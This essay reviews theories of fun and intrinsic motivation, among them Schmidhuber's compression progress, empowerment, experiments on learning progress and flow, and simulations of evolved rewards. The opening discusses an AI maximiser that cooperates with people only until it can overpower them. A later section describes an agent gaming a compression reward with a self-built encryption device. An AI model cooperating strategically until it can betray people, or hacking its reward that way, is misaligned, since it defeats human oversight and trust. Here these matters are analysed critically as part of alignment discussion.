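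Commenters on *Sympathetic Minds* disagreed about how reassuring the earlier period is. One said that a maximiser too weak to overpower people would work with them, to the benefit of both. Another replied that such an agent would always be one that "cannot overpower humans *yet*". The first then pointed out that betrayal is risky for an agent only just strong enough to overpower people, and that other parties may be watching. These considerations could keep the peace for some time, but only while the agent had much to lose from betrayal.

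Third parties who are watching can, in principle, protect people who have no power. If everyone punishes anyone who harms an infant, and also anyone who fails to join in, even a selfish agent does best to leave infants alone. However, a convention that ignores infants would be just as stable among selfish agents. Reciprocity can sustain the protective convention, but it gives such agents no reason to prefer it.

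Human sympathy often reaches further than this. Many of the students in Batson's experiment offered to take electric shocks for Elaine, whom they knew only from a screen and a questionnaire. Yudkowsky thinks sympathy is "on" by default in people, though he says he isn't sure. His example is a bystander to a war who winces at a photograph of a dead child, whichever side is named in the caption. One reader suggested that sympathy is instead off by default, and that people feel for others only after coming to see them as their own kind. Batson's results partly support this suggestion, because the women who could easily leave were far more willing to help if they thought Elaine was like them.

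A sympathetic agent and a calculating one may therefore be hard to tell apart while everyone around them has something to offer. They behave differently when power shifts, so good conduct towards useful partners is weak evidence of sympathy. Yudkowsky recommends natural selection as a model of a process without sympathy. It does not dull the pain of a fatally wounded animal, because doing so would not give the animal more offspring.

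Yet on his own account, this process produced creatures that wince at the pain of others. He suggests that a general tendency to feel what one's friends feel wins more favours than a specific urge to bring them food, as vampire bats do when they share blood. People with this general tendency don't check whether each sufferer can repay them, so they can also feel for those who never will. Selection for reciprocity may therefore have helped to produce a concern for others that reciprocity alone would not justify.

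## Theories that explain fun as learning

Under Yudkowsky's definition, an experience is novel only if it teaches something. Schmidhuber has argued since 1990 that a reward for learning can explain fun in general. If he is right, one short formula explains curiosity, jokes, music and science. That would remove several of the best examples supporting the premise that human felt values do not reduce to one quantity.

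The formula measures learning by compression. Writing out a million zeros takes a million bits, but an instruction to write a million zeros takes only a hundred or so. In the same way, a person who notices a pattern in their experience can describe that experience more briefly.

### A reward for saving bits

In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) divides a learner into a model of the world, which keeps improving, and a controller, which chooses what to do. Whenever the model improves, the controller receives a reward:

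reward = bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

Both models have to describe everything the learner has done and observed so far, including the latest observation. The count includes the bits needed to write down the model, because otherwise a model that stored the whole history would score perfectly.

Suppose Maria hears a piano piece of 1,000 notes, and each note is one of 64 possible notes, so it takes 6 bits to record. As long as the notes seem unrelated to her, she needs 6,000 bits to store the piece. Then she notices that a theme of 100 notes occurs six times. She can store the theme once (600 bits), the 400 other notes (2,400 bits) and the places where the theme occurs (say 100 bits), which makes 3,100 bits in all. Her reward is the 2,900 bits she saves. If she plays the recording again and notices nothing new, her reward is 0.

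Schmidhuber uses this to distinguish beauty from interest. Something is beautiful to an observer if she can describe it briefly, given what she already knows, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. The piano piece may therefore stay beautiful after it stops being interesting.

A dark room offers no reward because there is nothing left to compress, and a screen of white noise offers none because no model gets better at compressing it. The first version of Schmidhuber's theory, from 1990, rewarded the model's errors instead of its improvement, so a learner could keep watching the noise forever. He corrected this in 1991. In one of his later examples, red boxes contain unfamiliar but learnable patterns and blue boxes contain noise, and the controller only has to learn to open the next red box.

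Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal agent could explore without this reward. He recommends the reward for learners with limited computing power, which might otherwise take far too long to discover that curiosity is useful.

### Songs, physics and jokes

Schmidhuber applies the formula to people in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Someone choosing a song will avoid both one he has just heard ten times in a row and one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to him. He does best with a song that has something new in it but is familiar enough to pick up quickly. This also explains why people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to like Schönberg more than others do.

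Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to state and shortens the description of countless falling apples. A painter may do something similar by combining familiar things so that viewers notice what those things have in common, although the viewers often couldn't say which of their memories have become simpler. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, he saw an idiotic grin in the mirror each time he made progress. His small daughter had the same grin when she first managed to stand.

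He thinks comedians also combine familiar ideas so that the whole is shorter to describe than its parts. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered one of his talks live, reported the joke he opened with. Three prisoners about to die each have a last wish. The German wants to give a speech, and the Englishman wants to die before the German. The Englishman's wish seems arbitrary until the listener connects it with the speech, and then a single thought explains both wishes.

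The formula fits these cases quite well, but it gives the joke, the song and the law of gravity the same kind of reward in different amounts, so it doesn't explain why people laugh at the joke and not at the law. It also doesn't easily explain why people enjoy playing a record they know by heart. Schmidhuber can say that they enjoy it for other reasons, as he does for a song that recalls a first kiss or a hot bath on a cold day. But with each exception, the theory explains less of pleasure in general.

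The New Atlantis objected that creative work often adds detail rather than removing it. Even if a Jackson Pollock painting is based on fractals, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber has a fair reply, because he places the reward in the viewer's gradual discovery of order, which requires a painting to look at. This reply assumes that viewers find order in Pollock's work.

### The device that reveals its key

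The talk took place at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Afterwards Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that an agent maximising gains in compression would build a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key, rather than do science or make art.

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key and sends the result to the agent. With a good cipher, the result looks like noise. When the device shows the key, the agent can replace the million bits with an instruction to encrypt a million zeros under that key. Say the instruction takes 100 bits, assuming the agent already has a program for the cipher.

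- With the old model, the stream and the key cost 1,000,000 + 128 = 1,000,128 bits.
- With the new model, the instruction and the key cost 100 + 128 = 228 bits.
- The reward is 1,000,128 − 228 = 999,900.

The device can then choose another random key and start again. The agent saves 99.98 per cent of the bits it receives, and no activity could do much better, because it can't save more than it receives. Science and art can match this rate only if almost everything the agent observes looks random at first and turns out to be almost perfectly regular.

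Learning to expect the trick would not make the agent bored with it, because the agent still wouldn't know the key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. So the agent has to store the whole million bits until the device reveals the key, however many times it has used the device before. Its learned value for the device rises towards 999,900 and stays there. The prediction error falls to 0, but the agent maximises reward, so it keeps using the device.

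The reply would work if fun were the prediction error, meaning progress beyond what one expected. This might fit people better, since their happiness from moment to moment seems to follow prediction errors. But it would be a poor goal for an ideal agent. An agent with correct expectations expects a prediction error of 0 from every act, so it has no reason to choose one act over another.

Another repair is to reward only improvements that help the agent predict what comes next. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past will generally do this, but a key explains only the million bits already received, because the next million have a different key. However, the agent could get around the new rule by building a device that reveals each key halfway through its million bits, which would make the second half entirely predictable.

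Newer work on the theory makes the device even more attractive. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) define interestingness as the compression progress that a learner can expect in future, because the learner has to decide where to look before it knows what it will learn there. They prove, under two general assumptions about what data are likely, that the best sign of further progress is how recently the last breakthrough came. Roughly, each additional bit of model complexity without a breakthrough halves the chance of another. By that rule alone, an agent would soon give up on an encrypted stream. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber also expect mature learners to develop a sense of what kinds of data tend to yield to analysis, so an agent that had used the device a few times would recognise an encrypted stream as the most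 interesting thing in its world.

### What the agent can compute

Moshe Looks discusses a similar case in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A random-number program turns a short seed into a very long sequence that looks random, and someone who then looks up the seed can compress the whole sequence. This gain in compression can be arbitrarily large, but most people would find it very uninteresting.

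Looks shows that the result depends on how the agent scores descriptions. If only length matters, the problem disappears, because a short program can try every key until one turns the stream into something regular. That program already describes the stream without being given the key, so receiving the key shortens the description by almost nothing.

Schmidhuber has also proposed a measure that includes running time, in which halving the time counts the same as removing one bit. Trying 2¹²⁸ keys then adds 128 bits, and the time each test takes adds about log₂ 128 = 7 more. The key therefore adds about 135 bits before the device reveals it and 128 bits afterwards, so revealing it reduces the total by about 7 bits instead of a million.

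Both calculations assume an agent that can use a program it could never finish running. Looks notes that Schmidhuber intended the theory for agents with limited computing power, and such agents cannot compress the stream until the key appears. Looks therefore suggests weighting different kinds of data, so that faces, music and the contents of books count for a lot and encrypted zeros count for nothing. This probably brings the theory closer to human interests, but someone has to specify the weights. A list of everything people find worth understanding may be very long, and the original formula's simplicity was the main reason to think it answered Yudkowsky.

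He also thinks that people are too impatient to follow the formula. In the standard theory, a reward r that comes t hours from now is worth r × γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals behave more as if it were worth r/(1 + t). Suppose Maria can skip to the last page of a detective novel and get a reward of 5, or read on for three hours and get a reward of 10. Ten hours beforehand, skipping is worth 5/11 = 0.45 to her and reading on is worth 10/14 = 0.71, so she plans to read on. When she has the book in her hands, skipping is worth 5 and reading on is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so she turns to the last page. Under the standard theory with γ = 0.9, she would prefer to read on at both times.

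Looks concludes that people prefer experiences that stop them from using up the fun too fast, even when a more disciplined person could get more fun in total from something else. A film in a cinema is one example, because the audience can't skip to the end.

### Describing fun and choosing a goal

According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Summit as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis reported a theory of how curiosity, art and humour work, and Schmidhuber's papers mostly defend that theory. A formula could describe human fun correctly and still be bad to maximise, so the counterexample affects the claim about AI goals differently from the claim about how curiosity, art and humour work.

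The device alone does not refute the theory as a description of people. The reward depends on what the observer can compress, and nobody can run a modern cipher in their head. A million encrypted zeros and the key that follows them would all look like noise to Maria, and the formula correctly predicts that she would be bored.

A small cipher is harder for Schmidhuber's theory to explain. Suppose a newspaper prints a coded message of 200 letters, with the key on the next page. Whether Maria works out the key or turns the page to read it, the message compresses to the same length. But people who like such puzzles generally don't turn the page. Schmidhuber could say that solving the puzzle also teaches her something about codes. That is true of her first few puzzles, but it is less convincing for someone who has solved one every morning for thirty years.

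Compression progress fails as a goal for a powerful machine because such a machine can run the cipher and build the device. People ordinarily get compression progress from science, music and conversation because they have no more efficient source. An agent that can rearrange its surroundings can find one, and then has no reason to keep the others. Yudkowsky argues that people who propose a single quantity as a goal tend to think of the familiar things that increase it, not of whatever would increase it most.

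### Fun Theory

In December 2008 and January 2009, shortly before the Summit, Yudkowsky published a series of posts called Fun Theory. He asked what a good future would contain once technology had removed poverty, disease and drudgery. He gave a set of conditions for a life that people would still find worth living, but no formula.

One is challenge. Nobody would want a computer game that opened with the words "You have won". Yudkowsky infers that people want to be solving problems as well as to have solved them, so a future that did everything for them would lack something they want.

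The challenges also have to teach something new. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where a man who lives as software has altered himself to enjoy carving table legs, and carves more than a hundred thousand. Even if every leg is different, he eventually has nothing left to learn from them. Schmidhuber's formula implies the same conclusion, since the carver would get no reward once his model of table legs stopped improving.

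The formula explains less about the remaining conditions. Yudkowsky thinks that what people do should have real and lasting consequences, preferably for other people they care about, and that they should succeed largely by their own efforts. But compression progress is the same whether a rescue is real or simulated, and whether Maria found the key herself or read it on the next page.

His evidence is mostly introspection, plus examples from games and fiction. Millions of people enjoy games in which nothing is at stake, so real consequences can't be necessary for a few hours of fun. It is more plausible that they are necessary over a whole life, which is what the series is about. Someone might love games and still be unhappy to learn that she would never do anything else.

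Fun Theory is thus partly about enjoyment and partly about what is worth enjoying. Schmidhuber's theory covers only enjoyment, and leaving out the second subject is not a fair reason to reject it. But if people care about stakes and effort when they plan their lives, a reward for learning leaves out some of their values, even if it fully explains enjoyment.

### Empowerment

The main rival to compression progress as a single source of intrinsic motivation is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe later. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent's next few acts can carry about its later observations. If acts have certain effects, this reduces to

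empowerment = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about)

If Maria can walk to eight different places in the next quarter of an hour, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If someone locks her in and she can reach only one, it is 0 bits. If she learns to ride a bicycle and can reach 32, it is 5 bits. A machine whose display changes at random adds nothing to her empowerment, because the buttons she presses don't affect what it shows.

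Empowerment explains some things that compression progress doesn't. It gives Maria a reason to want the bicycle after she has mastered it, and to value freedom even when she learns nothing from it. It also explains why a person might want money, health and friends before knowing what she will need them for. Yudkowsky's encryption device offers no empowerment beyond whatever control the agent has over the device.

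Some writers on AI go much further. They argue that most of what people want, including fun, comes down to empowerment, with the exception of sex, food, children and simple pleasures. They also argue that a machine could serve people well by maximising their empowerment, because options are useful for almost any goal. But the exceptions already cover a large part of human life. Someone who only ever kept her options open would also never use any of them, and people take pleasure in giving options up, for example when they make a promise or ride a roller coaster they can't steer.

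Empowerment also has extreme cases. A panel with a thousand switches, each controlling one lamp, lets Maria produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different patterns, so it gives her 1,000 bits of empowerment if she has time to set all the switches. The bicycle gives her far less, though it is surely more fun. One could stop counting patterns of lamps as different outcomes, but then somebody again has to decide which differences matter.

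Empowerment has better support as one motive among several. In a 2023 paper, Franziska Brändle and colleagues analyzed how 29,493 people played *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players combine four starting elements into hundreds of objects. Players preferred combinations that seemed likely to produce objects useful for making others, not just combinations that were likely to work. This preference disappeared in a version that replaced the familiar objects with meaningless ones, so it seems to depend on what people know about the world.

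### Choosing what to learn

Schmidhuber proposed that psychologists test whether people find a task most rewarding when their predictions improve fastest. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied the related question of whether people choose the tasks on which they are improving. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three of the families, a rule linked the monster's appearance to the food it liked, and the rules differed in difficulty. In the fourth, the answers were random.

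After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free turns. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as they could for a test, and let the other 186 do as they liked. Everyone received one dollar, however well they did. Players with no test spent 33 per cent of their turns on the easiest family and between 21 and 23 per cent on each of the others. Players preparing for the test spent 37 per cent on the random family, where there was nothing to learn.

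Ten and colleagues then fitted each player's choices with a formula:

value of a family = a × recent success + b × recent progress

Success was the number of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and progress was the change in success over those turns. The formula fitted better than success or progress alone for 71 per cent of those preparing for the test and 74 per cent of the others. Following progress also seemed to steer players towards what they could learn, as Schmidhuber proposes. Of the players who mainly followed progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out low success rates. The second group spent more time on the random monsters.

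This is good evidence that people can sense their own progress and that some of them use it, but it doesn't show that most people seek progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation above 0.6 in both. Because the averages were so close to zero and the spread was so large, many players must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid the families on which they were improving.

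In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely among environments that produced noisy but learnable sequences. People were more likely to stay where they were learning faster. When they moved on, both the progress they expected to make and how new an environment looked influenced which one they chose.

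If interest depends on progress per unit of effort, people should be less curious about answers that take more time or effort. Schmidhuber says his learner loses interest in data when compressing something else would take less effort. Yet *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that the effort people expected to put in did not affect how curious they were. People may be just as curious about something that takes a long time and still decide not to pursue it.

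Researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. *The Curious U*, a comparison of theories of curiosity, notes that the learning-progress theory has no standard definition of progress and that several mechanisms would qualify. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that any change in performance should count, including a decline. Suppose a familiar game changes its rules and Maria starts to lose. On a signed measure, her progress is negative, which gives her a reason to quit even though she now has more to learn than before. Chartouny and colleagues call for new experiments to decide among the definitions. Until then, a defender of the theory can choose whichever definition best fits the data.

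### Which levels players enjoy

Most of the evidence from the monster game was about what people chose, not how much they enjoyed it. *Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) tested enjoyment with data from three commercial or hobby video games whose players design levels for one another and rate them. If fun comes from learning, levels of medium difficulty should be the most popular, because players learn most from them.

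| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty | Measure of enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robozzle*, a puzzle game | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' ratings | Share of votes that were positive |
| *Trackmania*, a racing game | 138,662 | 614,770 | Category set by the level's creator | Number of awards |
| *Super Mario Maker*, a jumping game | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who failed to finish | Share of players who gave a star |

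Players liked medium-difficulty levels best in all three games. The *Robozzle* result is the weakest, since players may call a level medium because they enjoyed it. *Super Mario Maker* has the best measure of difficulty, based on more than 32 million attempts, but its players also liked very easy levels more than slightly harder ones. They preferred levels that were about as hard as the creator had announced, and this effect was statistically much clearer, at 40 standard errors from zero compared with 9 for difficulty itself.

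The researchers then ran two experiments in which participants earned nothing for playing well. In one, 98 people guessed the numbers that machines would produce, and could leave each machine whenever they liked after three guesses. Each machine's numbers varied around an average, with variances from 0.1 to 1,000, and people stayed longest with a machine whose variance was 1. A simulated learner that started with an expected variance of about 10 made lasting progress on machines with variances of 10 and 100, but soon had little left to learn at 1. A lower starting expectation would shift the most lasting progress to a lower variance, so the theory can fit the result, but only by choosing that expectation after seeing where people stayed longest.

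In the other experiment, 44 people uncovered tiles on grids of hidden numbers. Neighbouring tiles had similar values on smooth grids and unrelated values on rough ones. People opened the most tiles on fairly smooth grids, though these were smoother than the ones the simulation favoured. They also opened more tiles when the numbers were high, even though they learned no more from high numbers than from low ones. The points did not add up to anything, and the researchers had told people they would not be paid for them.

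Brändle and colleagues conclude that enjoyment depends on success and expectations as well as learning. This only partly fits Fun Theory, because players want a challenge but also like to win without much effort and to see large numbers. It is a bigger problem for Schmidhuber's theory, because his formula doesn't predict that a high score on an easy level would be fun.

Other experiments separate learning from difficulty more directly. Brändle and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which a game kept adjusting its difficulty so that players made no progress. The researchers found no link between enjoyment and how well the difficulty matched players' skill, as one would expect if medium difficulty appeals to people only because it lets them learn. Breitsohl and Deterding had 1,699 people play versions of an action game that differed in how elaborately it responded to each move. Players'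 curiosity predicted their enjoyment better than their sense of competence or of having an effect, and of the three, only curiosity predicted how long they chose to keep playing. But players reported their own curiosity and enjoyment, and being curious about a game is not the same as learning from it.

These studies don't show how much of the variation in reported fun can be explained by learning. The data from the three video games include enjoyment ratings and the difficulty of the levels, but not what each player learned. The experiments measure or simulate learning, but mostly use choices and persistence as a stand-in for fun. In the monster game, how strongly people challenged themselves, together with their instructions and early scores, explained about 16 per cent of the variation in final performance, which is a measure of learning rather than fun.

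The players' choices in that game provide the closest thing to an answer. On a standard measure of how badly a model fits, random choice scores 693 and the formula with both success and progress scores 492, an improvement of 29 per cent. On average, the full formula beats each player's next-best model by only about 22 points, or 3 per cent of the score for random choice. Progress therefore seems to add a small amount to what success already explains. Most of the variation in players' choices remains unexplained, even in a game designed to bring out the effects of learning.

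### Flow and invented goals

People often have the most fun when they are absorbed in an activity, a state psychologists call flow. The usual explanation is that the task is neither too easy nor too hard. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman, 2022) proposes instead that flow depends on the mutual information between a person's means and her end. This is the number of bits by which knowing the means she uses reduces uncertainty about whether she will reach her end.

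Suppose a player hits half of her targets. In one game, every hit wins a point and every miss loses one. Before each attempt, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will win, as with a coin toss. Knowing whether she hit removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between hitting and winning is 1 bit. In another game, a hit wins with a probability of 0.8 and a miss wins with a probability of 0.2. She still wins half the time, but knowing whether she hit leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. The theory predicts more flow in the first game, although the average reward is the same in both.

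Five experiments, four of them preregistered, support the prediction. Across several activities, raising the mutual information increased flow, and with it attention and enjoyment.

The player in this example need not be learning anything, since she may have known the rules for years and may never improve. The theory still predicts that medium difficulty is most absorbing, because if she always hits or always misses, her attempts don't vary and so carry no information about the result. Schmidhuber's formula makes the same prediction for a different reason, so a preference for medium levels, like the one in the video games, is not specific evidence for learning. Mutual information is close to empowerment, since both measure how strongly results depend on what a person does.

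All these theories take the player's goal as given, but people often make up their own goals in play. The developmental psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz showed in 2023 that four- and five-year-olds were efficient when they had to fetch or find something for a practical purpose, but chose harder ways than necessary to do the same kind of thing when they were playing. Chu and Schulz suggest that this may help children learn in the long run, because an arbitrary problem gives them something to think about. If so, the reward for learning may explain why children play at all, but it would not explain why a child decides that the floor is lava and cares about not touching it.

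Guy Davidson and colleagues represent such invented goals as small computer programs that produce rewards. For *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), they asked people to make up single-player games in a virtual room full of toys and furniture, and translated about a hundred of these games into code. A typical program might give a point for each ball thrown into a bin from a certain spot. The researchers then trained a model to tell the human games from scrambled versions and used it to generate new games. People could not tell the new games from human ones when the new games were similar in kind to the human examples.

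The model's score for a game also predicted how much fun people thought it would be to play. The score combines many features of the programs, with weights that the model learned from games people had invented. It does not measure compression progress or empowerment.

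## How simple rewards can produce many values

A child who pretends the floor is lava cares about a rule she has just made up, at least during the game. No gene could have specified that rule, and following it brings her no food. If reward produced human values, simple inherited reward signals must somehow lead people to care about things other than those signals. This could happen if natural selection shaped what a nervous system finds rewarding, and learning within a lifetime then attached value to particular people, rules and projects.

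### One criterion, many drives

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and biologists call the measure of this success inclusive fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why people don't consciously pursue it. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and selection has no foresight, so it could only preserve drives that had already tended to increase the number of offspring, such as those for sweet food, sex and allies. He describes people as "a thousand shards of desire" and calls the shards godshatter, after a science-fiction novel in which a godlike being packs fragments of itself into a human mind.

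*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes the same process using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors", meaning substitutes for natural selection. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. These substitutes can fail, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, and evolution has added others that correct their errors. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and an animal that can imagine the pain walks round the bush.

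*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* says that organisms never add these selectors up into a single utility. That may be right about the mechanism, but a single utility can still represent the choices of an animal with many drives, as long as those choices are consistent enough.

### A reward for drinking

A single drive for offspring might seem more efficient than a thousand shards. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested a small version of this idea with simulated animals that learn by trial and error. They scored each reward function as follows:

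score of a reward function = average fitness of the animals that learn by it

A reward function's score is an average over many environments. One candidate function rewards exactly the events that count as fitness, so the best function must score at least as high as this one. The simulation can show whether another function scores higher and, if so, what it rewards.

The animals live on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one animal's world to the next. Eating removes hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty animal can't eat, and thirst returns after ten steps on average. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions on lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave these rewards:

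| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal thus receives 0.04 less reward for each step it is thirsty, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst like this. But when the penalty was too large, animals kept drinking and ate too little. The second row seems to reward thirst when animals are not hungry, but this makes little difference because they are almost always hungry.

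The penalty helps because it gives immediate feedback. Under a reward for food alone, an animal that drinks gets no reward until it has walked back to the food, so it has to learn the value of drinking step by step, backward from the food along the whole route. Water matters in every world, so the reward function can include it from birth, but its location varies, so each animal has to learn where it is. Drinking is only a means to fitness, but these animals find relief from thirst rewarding in its own right.

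### Play and worms

In the second simulation, the food is in two boxes. An animal has to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escapes. In one condition the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a life of 20,000, so the animal cannot gain any fitness in its youth. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal −0.01 when one of the boxes was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Animals with this reward spent their youth opening boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food appeared. Animals with the best fitness-based reward had to wait until food appeared to learn that opening boxes leads to it.

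The largest effect is in a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can't see a worm until it gets there, and each time it eats one, the next appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans ahead, but its model of the world has no memory of where it has just looked, so it expects worms where it found them before and gets stuck. When rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

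The best reward function brought 408.7 worms. It gave the bird 0.147 for having eaten and

0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

for any act, where c is the number of steps since the bird last did the same thing in the same place. An act it last did ten steps ago earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for eating. A bird that gets far more reward for novelty than for worms thus eats about 376 times as many worms as one that gets reward only for worms.

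This gives Yudkowsky's boredom a plausible origin, since the bird's taste for novelty never wears off. But the bird would be content to cycle through the same three corridors forever, because its reward depends only on how recently it did something, not on whether it can still learn from doing it. It therefore lacks most of what *In Praise of Boredom* describes.

All these rewards compensate for the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues note that in a stable world, an animal that lived long enough and learned well enough would maximise fitness with a simple reward for fitness. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that an agent that fully understands its world does best by valuing only the number of its descendants. An agent that lacks this understanding, as human ancestors did, gains from also valuing intermediate acts such as eating and sex.

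The simulations show that such rewards can be useful, but they don't show that human drives arose this way. The researchers searched through functions built from a few features they had chosen, and in the box world they set the rate at which boxes close so that moving between the two boxes would be beneficial. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to real evolution by simulating births and deaths in populations that inherit their reward functions with mutations. Too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food. If the same is true of people, chance may have shaped their minor pleasures more than their major ones.

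### Why success stops satisfying

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they think they should have. Neither habit makes them happier, so Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether such habits help a learner. Their simulated agents search a grid for food, and the researchers chose the weights in this formula:

reward = w₁ × food + w₂ × (food − expected food) + w₃ × (food − aspiration)

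The second term produces habituation, because food that the agent has come to expect adds little. The aspiration in the third term is a fixed standard that the designer sets. For each combination of terms, the researchers looked for the weights that brought the most food:

| Reward depends on | Food stays put (2,500 steps) | Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Food alone | 1,322 | 840 |
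| Food minus expectation | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Food minus aspiration | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Both comparisons | 2,067 | 2,846 |

Comparison with an aspiration produces most of the gain. Habituation alone adds a good deal when the food moves but little in the stable world, where the results for single agents had a standard deviation of about 600.

The aspiration makes the agent explore. If its aspiration is 0.95, every empty square gives it a reward of −0.95, so squares it has visited soon look worse than squares it has not. The aspiration also helps the agent leave when the food has gone. If an agent gets one unit of food at every step and discounts each further step by a factor of 0.99, then without an aspiration it comes to value its place at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With an aspiration of 0.95, it gets only 0.05 a step and values the place at 5. If the food then disappears and the learning rate is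 0.1, both estimates fall by 0.1 at the first step. After 52 steps, the lower estimate drops below 0, which is the value of a square the agent has never tried, and the agent moves on. Without an aspiration, the estimate is still about 95 at that point.

Dubey and his colleagues use the reward an agent experiences as a rough measure of its happiness. By that measure, the agents that found the most food were moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would be pleased with every empty square and probably never find any food. Setting the aspiration too high also caused problems. In a larger world with little food, some agents began to avoid the food, because eating sent them back to a starting point they had learned to dislike. Lowering the aspiration by a tenth halfway through life helped prevent this.

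This is suggestive at best as an explanation of human discontent. Apart from the comparisons, the agents explored mainly by acting at random, and better explorers might gain less from dissatisfaction. But Dubey and colleagues show that a reward can serve its purpose well without making the agent content. This matters for hedonists who treat reward as a measure of what is good for people.

### When the reward stops

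Natural selection may have given infants a tendency to become attached to whoever looks after them, but it can't have given Maria a drive aimed at her father in particular. She had to learn to care about him, and the update rule for learned values suggests how. His voice and face were followed by food, comfort and conversation, so they acquired value in the same way the restaurant's sign did.

However, this kind of value should disappear when the rewards do. Suppose Maria's father develops dementia. He no longer recognises her, the visits give her no pleasure, and nobody else knows whether she goes. Some children in her position stop visiting, but many continue for years.

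Psychologists once had the same problem with curiosity. Clark Hull's theory traced all motives to bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through learning. According to Singh and colleagues, most psychologists gave up this explanation of curiosity because animals keep working for a chance to explore even if exploring never leads to food, whereas a learned substitute for food loses its appeal unless food follows it fairly often. Natural selection could have made exploration rewarding from birth, but it could not have done the same for Maria's father, so an account of how reward produced her concern has to explain why that concern lasts.

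### Desire as treating something as a reward

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder answer by using "reward" for the thing that sets off the brain's reward signal, whereas reinforcement-learning theorists use it for the signal itself. In their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014), they hold that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that the thought or perception of its happening drives reward learning. If Maria wants her father to be comfortable, his comfort is the reward, and the signal in her brain only registers it.

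So the visits are rewarded after all. When he calms down because she hums a tune, she learns to hum it again, even if she feels no pleasure. On this theory, wanting his comfort means learning in this way from what comforts him. Pleasure and the urge to act are normal effects of a desire, not the desire itself.

A critic can imagine a woman whose brain injury has stopped all learning from reward. She still asks how her father is and weeps if the answer is bad, so she seems to want him to be well. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, like water. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and it doesn't matter that people can imagine water made of something else. If reward learning normally underlies the urge to act and the pleasure of success, then desire is reward learning, and the injured woman shows some of the usual signs of desire without having any.

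The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory depend on how the brain works. If wanting, liking and learning are as separate as Berridge's experiments suggest, it is less obvious why learning, rather than either of the others, should count as desire. The theory also describes what Maria's concern is but explains little about how her father's comfort became a reward.

### Concepts that carry feelings

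In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) focuses on that history. He proposes that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. As an example of this grouping, he cites a program that learned to play Atari games. Its internal representations of two moments in *Space Invaders* were similar if the moments were about equally promising, even when they looked quite different on the screen.

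In people, the concepts also take on affect, a positive or negative feeling, and Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its learned values in this form. The feeling can spread from one concept to another. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one. Some concepts keep their value after the original source of reward is gone. Sotala calls these values intrinsic, as opposed to instrumental values, which lose their appeal.

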